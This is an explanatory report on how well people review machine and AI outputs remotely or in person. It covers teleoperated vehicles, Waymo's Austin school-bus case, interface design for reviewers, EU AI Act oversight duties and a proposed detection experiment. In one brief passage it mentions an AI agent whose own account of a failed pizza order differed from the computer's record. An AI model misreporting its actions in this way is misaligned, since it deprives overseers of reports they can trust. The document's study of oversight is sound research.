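| Motion | The truck keeps braking slightly for obstacles that do not exist |
| Sound | The truck fails to give way to an ambulance that is still out of sight |
| View to the sides | The truck starts to turn with a cyclist beside it |
| Depth | The truck passes parked cars too closely |
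| The last fraction of a second | The truck has already started to move, but the screen shows it waiting |
| The minutes before a request | The truck has misread several signs before the one it sends a question about |

A company can restore some of this information with microphones, more cameras or a moving seat. Each addition costs money, so it helps to know which missing information matters most.

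### Driving the same car from inside and outside

In *A Motion for No Motion* (Schippers, Schrank and colleagues, 2025), 20 people drove a real Toyota Prius around a small closed track in the Netherlands. Each person drove it from the driver's seat, from a remote station, and from the same station with a platform that reproduced the car's movements. The station had three curved screens and headphones that carried sound from the car. Its round-trip delay was roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds, and remote driving was limited to 11 km/h.

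People rated their situation awareness more than 30% higher in the car than at the station. They rated their workload about 70% higher at the station without the moving platform, and over 80% higher with it. They also judged distances less well from the station, leaving more room than they needed when they had to pass an obstacle at about 1.5 metres and stopping further from a line on the ground. They kept to the middle of a marked lane about equally well in all three conditions.

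Participants said the moving platform helped them feel the road surface, but it did not significantly improve their driving, workload or situation awareness. A better view may therefore help more than artificial motion at low speed. Schippers and colleagues suspect that the camera position made distances hard to judge. Their paper's results section reports faster driving from the station, but its discussion reports slower driving. This inconsistency makes the good lane keeping hard to interpret, because slower driving would have made that task easier.

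*Driving Experience and Behavior Change in Remote Driving* (Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues, 2024) also compared remote driving with driving from inside a real car, with a speed limit of 18 km/h and a video delay of about 120 milliseconds. When driving remotely, participants strayed further from the line they were following and corrected their steering more often. They adjusted the accelerator less often, which the researchers attribute to a weaker sense of speed. The study had only five drivers, and all of them drove from inside the car first, so practice may have helped their remote driving or tiredness may have harmed it.

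Sound and vibration may restore part of the sense of speed, as they did in a virtual experiment by Zhao, Nybacka and colleagues. In the same experiment, motion feedback helped people feel the road surface but did not significantly improve their performance in a more dynamic driving task.

These experiments measured how well people drive, whereas a supervisor has to notice when a vehicle drives badly. But someone who cannot judge a 1.5-metre gap on a screen will probably struggle to tell whether the truck has left enough room. Remote drivers kept extra distance, which suggests that remote supervisors might object to some safe passes, although people may be less cautious when they are only watching.

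### Hazards on a screen

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* measured detection more directly. Two operators supervised a ground vehicle as it moved along a fence at 7 km/h. One steered it, and the other used a second camera to look for obstacles and for hazards on the fence. In a trial of about an hour with 100 events, including vehicle faults, they took an average of 4 seconds to identify obstacles and missed 3% of them.

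Every obstacle the remote operators missed was a hole. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* explains that holes are harder to see than obstacles above the ground, such as logs. The loss of depth on a screen may have made the holes even harder to see, but no one was on board, so the experiment cannot show whether someone in the vehicle would have seen them.

At 7 km/h, the vehicle travels about 8 metres in 4 seconds. A truck at 50 km/h would travel about 56 metres, so a detection time that is acceptable beside a fence could be far too long on a road. The two operators also lost time because the one who spotted a hazard had to tell the other to stop.

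#### Feeling aware with the screens off

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether vibration could make up for some of what a screen leaves out. In a simulator, 18 participants monitored a self-driving car or a drone while up to three other vehicles suddenly converged on it. Participants used screens, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both.

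People rated their situation awareness higher with the vest and the screens than with the screens alone, and their workload was no higher. They also rated their situation awareness higher with the vest alone, when the screens were off and they couldn't see the road.

Such ratings therefore call for caution. The vest could indicate where the hazards were because the simulation controlled them. A vest for the paint truck's supervisor would probably depend on the truck's sensors, so it would stay still if they failed to detect a cyclist. With the screens off, the supervisor would have no independent evidence but might still feel well informed.

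The rating scale helps explain how this can happen. People rate how much the situation demands of them, how much attention they can supply, and how well they understand it. The usual formula combines the three:

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The score can therefore rise because a task feels easier, even if the person notices no more than before. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which this kind of rating was more closely related to people's confidence, while freezing the task and asking people what was happening measured what they knew. Schippers and colleagues used the rating scale, so part of their 30% difference may reflect how confident people felt. Their distance measurements do not have this problem.

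Recorded video makes it easy to pause a task and question the viewer. In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues stopped eight videos of driving scenes and had ten people describe what was happening and what could happen next. A company could train and test its remote assistants the same way, using scenes where it already knows what the vehicle did wrong.

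### Joining a trip late

A lapse in the supervisor's attention can delay a response much more than transmission does. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) reports a trial with a real 40-tonne truck that carried goods between two sites in north-east England. At certain points, a remote driver had to take over the driving or decide whether the truck should go. The remote drivers either watched the truck throughout or read from a tablet until a request came.

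| Average time after a request | Watching | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| First movement or words | 2.9 s | 8.2 s |
| Decision, or start of remote driving | 6.1 s | 10.3 s |
| Time between the two | 3.2 s | 2.1 s |

Reading on a tablet delayed the first response by 5.3 seconds, about 13 times the longest transmission delay in the Prius experiment. Part of that time was spent putting the tablet down. The slow response happens once per request, whereas transmission delay affects every movement of the wheel. Few trained remote drivers were available for the trial, so the averages are uncertain.

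The last row, calculated from the other two, shows that drivers who had been reading spent about a second less between their first response and their decision. They may have been studying the screens before they moved, or they may have decided after a shorter look, which would be another risk. The trial measured how quickly people decided, but not whether they were right. Because the truck stopped before handing over control, a slow decision would mostly have caused a delay, while a hasty one could have sent the truck into danger.

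The drivers with the tablet had been at their desk for the whole trip, while a remote assistant who handles requests from many vehicles may know nothing about the previous ten minutes. But being on board does not guarantee attention. Watching a reliable system is a vigilance task wherever the person sits, and a safety driver who was reading would probably also respond slowly.

The trial had nearly everything needed to compare people on board with people at a distance, but it did not make that comparison. A safety driver rode in the truck and talked to the remote driver by headset. Researchers could switch off the headsets, have both people judge the same trip by pressing a button whenever they thought the truck had made a mistake, and check the presses against the recordings.

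### A stopped school bus in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a case in which a remote assistant gave a self-driving vehicle the wrong answer. Some details in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), may change.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. An empty self-driving car belonging to Waymo, an Alphabet company, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, as Texas law requires. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.

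The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

The software had correctly stopped the vehicle, but the human's answer led it to do something illegal. This is the reverse of automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's mistake. Human review can add errors as well as remove them, and it adds more when the reviewer has poor evidence.

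The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain the agent's answer. Distance may have contributed. The question reached the agent after the car had stopped, so the agent may not have seen the lights come on. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so they could look off in a still picture or a jerky video. The agent may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading. The agent could also have seen the lights clearly and chosen the wrong answer by mistake.

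The incident shows that a remote assistant can cause a dangerous error, but it is unclear whether the same person would have answered correctly from the seat. Five human drivers also passed the bus, although they could see it directly. Some may have noticed the signals and ignored them, so their behaviour is poor evidence of what they saw.

A wrong "No" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have kept an empty car waiting for a minute. In signal detection terms, agents should therefore need very little evidence to report active signals. Waymo could enforce this by requiring a second agent to answer separately before a "No" releases a car that has stopped for a bus.

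#### Recalls and investigations

The remote agent's mistake was part of a larger problem. According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen such violations in Austin by January 2026. Waymo replied that none of the events involved a collision and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It also credited the school district with reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year.

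Waymo had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, on 10 December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer a month later. A software update can change when the car sends a question and what it does with the reply, but it cannot make a person answer correctly.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether an earlier recall was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The trade publication School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants.

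### Staffing and delay

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a company that keeps 70 remote operators available at any time. That figure means little without the number of vehicles and how often each one needs help. The paper also reports a company's assurance to lawmakers that its operators advise a vehicle only when it requests help and do not "control, steer, or drive" it. This arrangement limits the harm from transmission delay because nobody steers over the network, but an operator can still give the vehicle a wrong answer, as the case in Austin shows.

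The partners behind the truck in north-east England expect one remote driver to oversee several vehicles, according to Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024). This would save money, but more than one vehicle could need help at the same time. Suppose one person oversees ten trucks, and each needs three minutes of help an hour at unpredictable times. That person is busy for half of every hour, so nearly half of all requests will arrive while they are dealing with another truck. They may then answer late, or hurry the first decision to get to the second.

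Since 1 December 2025, a German ordinance has allowed companies to test remote driving on public roads. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which took part in the Prius experiment, says in its *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025) that remote workstations need more research before remote drivers perform as well as drivers inside the vehicle.

Regulators have little evidence on which to base a maximum delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) notes that most studies use simulations or controlled conditions, and that it is still poorly understood how network problems affect the accuracy with which people control a vehicle. A single limit may also not suit every job. A half-second delay matters much more to someone steering around a cyclist than to an assistant deciding whether a parked truck may leave.

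### What a control room does better

Remote supervisors cannot be hurt when a patrol vehicle falls into a pitfall or a truck crashes. In the Prius experiment, drivers left more room around obstacles when driving remotely than from the driver's seat, even though being out of danger might make people careless.

A control room also lets a company share a few well-trained people among many vehicles. If the paint truck needs a specialist for only three minutes an hour, a specialist in the cab would be idle most of the day. In earlier research from Newcastle, members of the public wanted remote drivers to be qualified and to know local roads and traffic rules, which is harder to arrange when one office serves several states. But local knowledge was probably not the problem in Austin, because the question was only about a bus and its lights.

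Remote assistants can act quickly when nobody is in the vehicle. After a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Novi called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The same office gave the wrong answer about the bus, but it was useful here because no one was in the car to make the call.

The cameras can show a remote supervisor things that a safety driver would miss, because a person in the seat can look only one way at a time. The Prius had eight cameras on its roof and recorded in every direction. Recordings also make mistakes easier to study. Investigators know the exact question and reply in the Austin case, whereas a safety driver who glanced at the bus and drove on would have left much less evidence. A company could show the same recordings to other assistants, without revealing the answer,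 and calculate their hit and false-alarm rates for active signals.

Recordings and cameras do not help when somebody has to touch the vehicle. Many of the failures that *When Stopping Fails* examines required emergency workers at the scene to contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. If the warehouse company supervised its paint truck from an office, it would still need someone who could reach the truck quickly.

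## What the cases share, and which information a review interface should keep

A company cannot send its remote reviewers everything an in-person reviewer would see and hear, so it has to choose what to send. The experiments on code, robots and vehicles can guide that choice only roughly, because each varied a different part of the review setting and few measured hits, false alarms and time together.

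### The results side by side

A dash in the table marks a gap in the evidence.

| What varied | Errors caught | False alarms | Time | Closeness to AI review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's trace, with or without a checklist and list of assumptions | 13 of 24 with each | 0 of 24 with, 2 of 24 without | 221 s with, 233 s without | The same task |
| AI answers heard or read | Errors lowered ratings less when heard | Correct answers rated about the same | – | Close, but people gave ratings and flagged nothing |
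| Political speeches as video or transcript | 27 points more with video | 12 points fewer with video | – | Distant: people looked for fakes, not mistakes |
| Two people or one at a flight simulator | No clear difference | – | – | Moderate |
| Groups or individuals using a risk algorithm | Fewer in groups | Fewer in groups | – | Close |
| Second session spent meeting or rereading alone | 29% or 38% of known faults with a meeting, 47% without | Fewer with a meeting, in a separate experiment | Equal by design | Close to reviewing AI-written code |
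| Programmers' teammates in one building or two | Unknown, but 18% more comments in one building | – | Senior engineers wrote less code | Close, but people wrote the code |
| An evaluating observer or none | No reported gain | Fewer with an observer | – | Distant |
| A robot adviser in the room or on a screen | No clear difference | No clear difference | – | Moderate |
| Circuit boards with or without a robot's marks | 3.3 of 5 unmarked defects with, 4.2 without | – | About the same | Close |
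| A truck's remote driver watching or reading | – | – | First response after 2.9 s or 8.2 s | Moderate |

Some patterns appear in several rows, but the results do not show which setting is better, because ratings, comments and caught faults are different measures.

Adding evidence seems to affect reviewers differently from adding participants or observers. Sound and pictures made people better at telling fake speeches from real ones. When the only addition was a participant or observer, such as the risk algorithm or the evaluating observer, people often just flagged less. A company that wants a higher d′ should therefore consider what evidence its reviewers get before it considers who else is involved.

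Several of the hardest errors to catch were omissions, and people missed them even when they were close to the machine. A museum visitor accepted an incomplete account of the shelves, students missed events that the flight simulator's aid did not announce, and programmers overlooked refunds. In each case, nothing in the output drew attention to the gap. A separate list of what the output should contain, such as the week's deliveries, might help, provided that it does not come from the AI system under review.

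Shared responsibility helps explain why a second person sometimes adds so little. People checked less when they shared a monitoring task, and giving each person individual feedback restored the advantage of having two people. This suggests that an interface should record who checked what, whether the reviewers work in person or remotely.

### Text, source documents and traces

Text that stays on the screen is very easy to keep, and it mainly helps reviewers catch errors in content, such as a total that contradicts a table ten pages earlier. Four experiments with about 2,000 people found fairly consistent evidence that people judge faulty answers less critically when they hear them than when they read them. But the effect was small, and readers also rated faulty answers highly.

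Source documents expose a different kind of error. If a stock report wrongly lists 400 pallets and 400 is a believable number, nothing in the report distinguishes it from a correct figure, so the reviewer's d′ for that error is zero however hard they work. With the delivery note, the reviewer can compare the two figures and see the error.

That argument is stronger than the experimental evidence, which is thin. None of the experiments in the table gave source documents to some human reviewers and withheld them from others. The results from the ChatGPT-led research teams and from the language model that checked financial briefs both favour giving reviewers the originals, but neither isolates the effect of doing so on human reviewers. Having the sources is also not enough, since the online workers missed most of the errors that broke a rule shown on their screens.

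Checking sources takes time, so the interface should place the relevant passage next to each figure. The reviewer should also be able to open the whole document, because an AI system that misread a delivery note may link to the wrong line. The source also has to be independent of the output being checked. The museum robot's picture of the shelf was not, because it came from the same camera scan as the robot's spoken account.

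An action trace can reveal a bad assumption or a skipped step, such as an agent that never opened the aquarium's official website. But traces are long, and people who see reasonable-looking steps become convinced that the answer is right. The evidence comes from studies with 12 participants each, and none of them compared reviewing with a trace to reviewing without one. A sensible layout would put the agent's assumptions at the top and leave the full trace one click away. It should also separate the agent's account of its actions from the browser's or computer's record of them, because the two can differ, as they did in the failed pizza order.

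A reviewer who sees one output at a time may also miss a slow decline, as most of the physicians in the heart-sound experiment seem to have done. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which checks single outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for problems across many outputs over days or weeks. Systemic oversight needs a history of outputs, reviewers' decisions and later corrections. It also suits remote work, because an analyst with a year of stock reports can see a trend that someone in the store aisle can't.

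### Live pictures and voices

A live view of the surroundings can expose errors that the documents share. If the delivery note is wrong, only someone who sees the pallets will notice. The view should come from a camera that the AI system does not use, preferably one the reviewer can move.

The evidence on detection is weak. The Prius drivers judged distances worse through a screen, but nobody seems to have compared how many of a machine's mistakes people catch in person with how many they catch on a screen. A picture can also create undue trust, as when genuine video made people more willing to accept an actor's voice.

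A voice can help identify a speaker, but a synthetic voice adds no information when it reads out a number. A human colleague's hesitation might be informative, although the experiments did not test that. The interface could therefore keep the output in writing and offer a call to a colleague.

### Pointing at the same thing

Two people discussing an output need to know they are talking about the same part of it. At the same desk, they can point to it. The best evidence on what happens when people cannot point comes from experiments in which one person guided another through a physical task.

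*Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003) describes experiments in which students repaired a bicycle. In the first experiment, 60 students worked alone or with a remote expert. Students with help took an average of 7.5 minutes per task and earned 79% of the points for quality, while those working alone took 16.5 minutes and earned 51%. Some of the experts could see the repair through a camera on the student's head and others could only talk, but the camera improved neither speed nor quality.

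The second experiment added a helper in the same room. Each of 25 students did one repair with the helper beside them, one with the head camera and one with sound alone.

| | Side by side | Head camera and sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per repair | 9 minutes | 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average number of utterances | 80 | 138 | 123 |

Repairs were also slightly better side by side, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The camera again had no measurable benefit. It showed only part of the scene, and the pairs spent time working out what the helper could see. Students could hold a part up to the camera and say "this", but helpers could not point back, and one complained, "If I could point to it, it's right there."

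The transcripts suggest how the setting might affect error detection. A helper standing beside the bicycle noticed that a student was turning a bolt the wrong way and said so. A helper on the audio link asked whether the seat looked rideable and had to accept the answer. The contractor who reads an AI agent's account of its own work is in much the same position as the helper on the audio link. These are selected examples, and Kraut and colleagues did not count how many mistakes the helpers caught in each condition.

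Gergle and colleagues separated the elements of a shared view more precisely in three experiments, with 12, 32 and 24 pairs. A helper who could see the solution to a four-piece puzzle described it to a partner in another room, who moved the pieces on a computer. The two could always talk without delay, but the researchers varied what the helper saw of the partner's work.

| What the helper saw | Average time per puzzle |
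|---|---|
| First experiment: live view | 51 s |
| First experiment: view delayed by 3 seconds | 69 s |
| First experiment: no view | 75 s |
| Second experiment: same orientation as the partner | 37 s |
| Second experiment: picture flipped and rotated | 86 s |
| Third experiment: whole work area | 55 s |
| Third experiment: area the size of four pieces | 59 s |
| Third experiment: area the size of one piece | 68 s |
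| Third experiment: no view | 92 s |

A three-second delay removed most of the benefit of seeing the work, and pairs with the delayed view were not significantly faster than pairs with no view. The same team found elsewhere that communication began to break down when the delay exceeded about 0.95 seconds. A live view helped most when the pieces had tartan patterns that were hard to describe, and pairs barely needed it when they could call a piece "the red one".

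Rotation caused the largest slowdown because "left" and "above" no longer meant the same thing to both people. Reviewers can have the same problem with documents. If one employee reads the stock report on paper and the other on a phone, "the figure at the top of page 3" may refer to two different figures. Fixed line numbers would solve most of this with little effort. The third experiment suggests that reviewers should also see some of the surrounding page, because pairs with a view of one piece could agree on what they were discussing but found it harder to follow the state of the whole puzzle.

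The type of pointing tool also matters. In a later experiment, 48 pairs built parts of a toy robot, and they took about 8.5 minutes whether the remote helper had a cursor or only video. Pairs working side by side took 6.5 minutes. A second experiment with 28 pairs let the helper draw on the video with a pen. Pairs averaged 6.6 minutes when the marks vanished after three seconds, compared with 8.0 minutes with video alone. Helpers mostly used the pen to point, but they also used it to show angles and directions, which a cursor does less well. A cursor may be enough for a written report, which has no parts to rotate or insert.

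These findings are good evidence that a shared view saves time in physical tasks, but weak evidence that it helps people find errors. In the first puzzle experiment, pairs solved nearly every puzzle correctly regardless of what the helper could see, because they knew what the right answer looked like and could keep trying until they reached it. Someone reviewing a stock report has no correct version to compare it with. Pointing could make small doubts easier to report, but it is unknown whether that would raise d′ or only lower the response criterion.

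### Asking questions

A reviewer can expose an output's unstated assumptions by asking questions, such as whether the family in the aquarium task lives in Washington State or whether 400 pallets would fit in the room. An answer from someone with independent information is more useful than one from the system that made the mistake.

The evidence that questions help is indirect. The experiment with one or two advisers let everyone ask questions, and nobody knows how many errors the follow-up questions at the online retailer caught. The Austin case shows that a wrong answer can also turn a machine's correct decision into a mistake.

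An interface could attach each question to a line of the output and send it, with the relevant source, to a named person. The contractor then wouldn't have to describe the passage, and the warehouse manager wouldn't have to search for it. The reviewer should be able to mark the output as unresolved while waiting. Otherwise the output could be approved at the deadline with the question still unanswered.

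### What reviewers asked for

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked people who had just checked an AI system's grading to design their own interface. The 12 participants were students and researchers in psychology or computer science, and all had grading experience. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check the AI's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each.

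That left less than 15 seconds for each answer. Most participants still began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI system's, which they found slow and frustrating. They later suggested checking only some answers, such as those with full or no marks, unusual ones, or those where a lost point would make a student fail. Some also considered choosing answers that were easy or fun to check, which would be a poor way to find errors.

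The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI system's abilities, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with colleagues. Their paper prototypes included filters, confidence scores, highlighted passages and reminders to take breaks. One group separated finding errors from fixing them, which fits the evidence that having to supply a correction discourages flagging. Another wanted a "Board of Shame" where graders could post strange answers, which would give remote reviewers an easy way to share them with each other.

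Some of the ideas could backfire. Sorting answers by the AI system's confidence directs people to low-confidence answers, so they would rarely see mistakes in high-confidence ones. Including a random sample of high-confidence answers would reduce that risk. Two groups left out a button for accepting each mark because they did not want to regrade everything, but without one, the record cannot show whether anyone checked a mark. Two groups proposed a friendly AI character, which might make the work more pleasant but people less critical. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a humanlike system may increase bias.

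The workshops show what reviewers find useful or tedious. They did not measure whether the prototypes, or the 12 design considerations that the researchers developed from them, would help anyone catch more errors. People do not always judge correctly whether a tool helps them catch errors, as the devil's advocate experiment showed.

### What Article 14 asks of an interface

The AI grading system in the workshops would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the warehouse's stock report probably would not. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, developers must design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

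The people responsible for oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The article does not require a particular channel or require reviewers to be near the system or each other, and it does not mention source documents, action traces or live video. A company could meet the article's terms with remote reviewers if they had enough information and the power to act. But a reviewer who sees only a finished text would struggle to monitor the system for faults, and one whose objections arrive a day later may be too late to stop anything.

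The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. Here "remote" describes the system's distance from the people it identifies, not the reviewer's. At least two competent people must have "separately verified and confirmed" a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. One objection is enough to block a match, so adding a second reviewer should block more correct matches as well as more wrong ones. If the second reviewer can see that the first approved the match, their judgments may no longer be independent.

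These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The clause on automation bias may achieve the least. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses on AI providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The flight simulator results support their concern, because warnings did not reduce the number of events students missed. A provider could warn every reviewer and still leave the contractor without a delivery note.

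Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess a requirement like human oversight. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but would need a test with known errors to find out whether people press it when they should.

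### A direct test of location and channel

Such a test could also answer the question the existing experiments leave open. Researchers would prepare 50 short AI-written stock reports, each in a correct version and a version with one planted error. Every reviewer would see 10 faulty reports and 40 correct ones, with the faulty 10 varying between reviewers. Each report's correct version would then be the control for its faulty version, so an odd but accurate figure could not distort the comparison.

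The errors should include contradictions within a report, figures that don't match a delivery note, missing products and unreasonable assumptions. Mistakes that AI systems have made would be better than invented ones. Researchers should use a pilot to remove errors that almost everyone or almost no one catches.

The researchers would then assign 336 people at random to six groups.

| | Report only | Report and source documents |
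|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56 people | 56 people |
| In pairs, on a call with a shared screen and pointer | 28 pairs | 28 pairs |
| In pairs, at the same desk | 28 pairs | 28 pairs |

Everyone would work away from the warehouse, so nobody could count the pallets. The pairs at a desk and the pairs on a call would have the same screen and documents, and both could talk and point, so any difference between them would come from sharing a room. Comparing the two columns would show what the source documents add.

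Everyone would first read the reports alone and record their doubts privately. The pairs would then discuss the reports and agree on a list of suspected errors, while the lone reviewers reread them for the same length of time. Researchers would compare each pair's list with its private records to see which errors the pair added or dropped after talking. They would also log the time spent on each report and allow people to stop early.

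Researchers would also form nominal pairs by combining the results of two lone reviewers who had seen the same versions, counting a report as flagged if either had flagged it. They would compare nominal and real pairs on d′ and the raw rates. If nominal pairs did as well as pairs at a desk, the benefit would come from having two people rather than from bringing them together.

#### How many reviewers it would take

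Suppose the researchers want to tell a hit rate of 70% from one of 80%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of faulty-output judgments in each condition is:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.8 and p̄ is their average, 0.75. The result is about 294 judgments.

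This assumes that all judgments are independent, but judgments by the same reviewer tend to be correlated. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of faulty outputs per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same reviewer. If each reviewer sees 10 faulty outputs and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the researchers need about 559 judgments, or 56 reviewers, per condition. Other assumptions would change these numbers considerably.

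| Faulty outputs per reviewer | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71 reviewers | 83 reviewers | 106 reviewers |
| 10 | 43 reviewers | 56 reviewers | 83 reviewers |
| 20 | 29 reviewers | 43 reviewers | 71 reviewers |

A pair that gives one joint answer counts as one reviewer in this calculation, so the design has 28 pairs in each cell. Combining cells gives 56 pairs at a desk and 56 on a call, or 56 with source documents and 56 without. Testing whether documents help more at a desk than on a call would take about four times as many pairs, if that difference were also 10 percentage points.

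The calculation covers only the hit rate. Comparing d′ is harder because the false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If false alarms stayed at 10% in both conditions and had the same correlation of 0.1, the researchers would need about 110 pairs per condition. They would need fewer if pairs that flagged more faulty reports also tended to flag more correct ones, because d′ removes differences in how readily pairs flag reports.

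Finding no difference between 56 pairs at a desk and 56 on a call would not prove that remote review is as good, because the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. Detecting a 5-point gap, between 70% and 75%, would take about 238 pairs per condition.

Errors would also be more common in the test than many reviewers are used to, which could keep them more alert than in ordinary work. Researchers could give some pairs a much longer series with few errors, but each pair would then supply less information about hits per hour of work.

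A second experiment could use the warehouse to compare three groups of reviewers. One group would be free to walk among the pallets, another would steer a camera, and the third would have only the documents. The planted errors should include incorrect delivery notes, because reviewers can detect those only by looking at the pallets.
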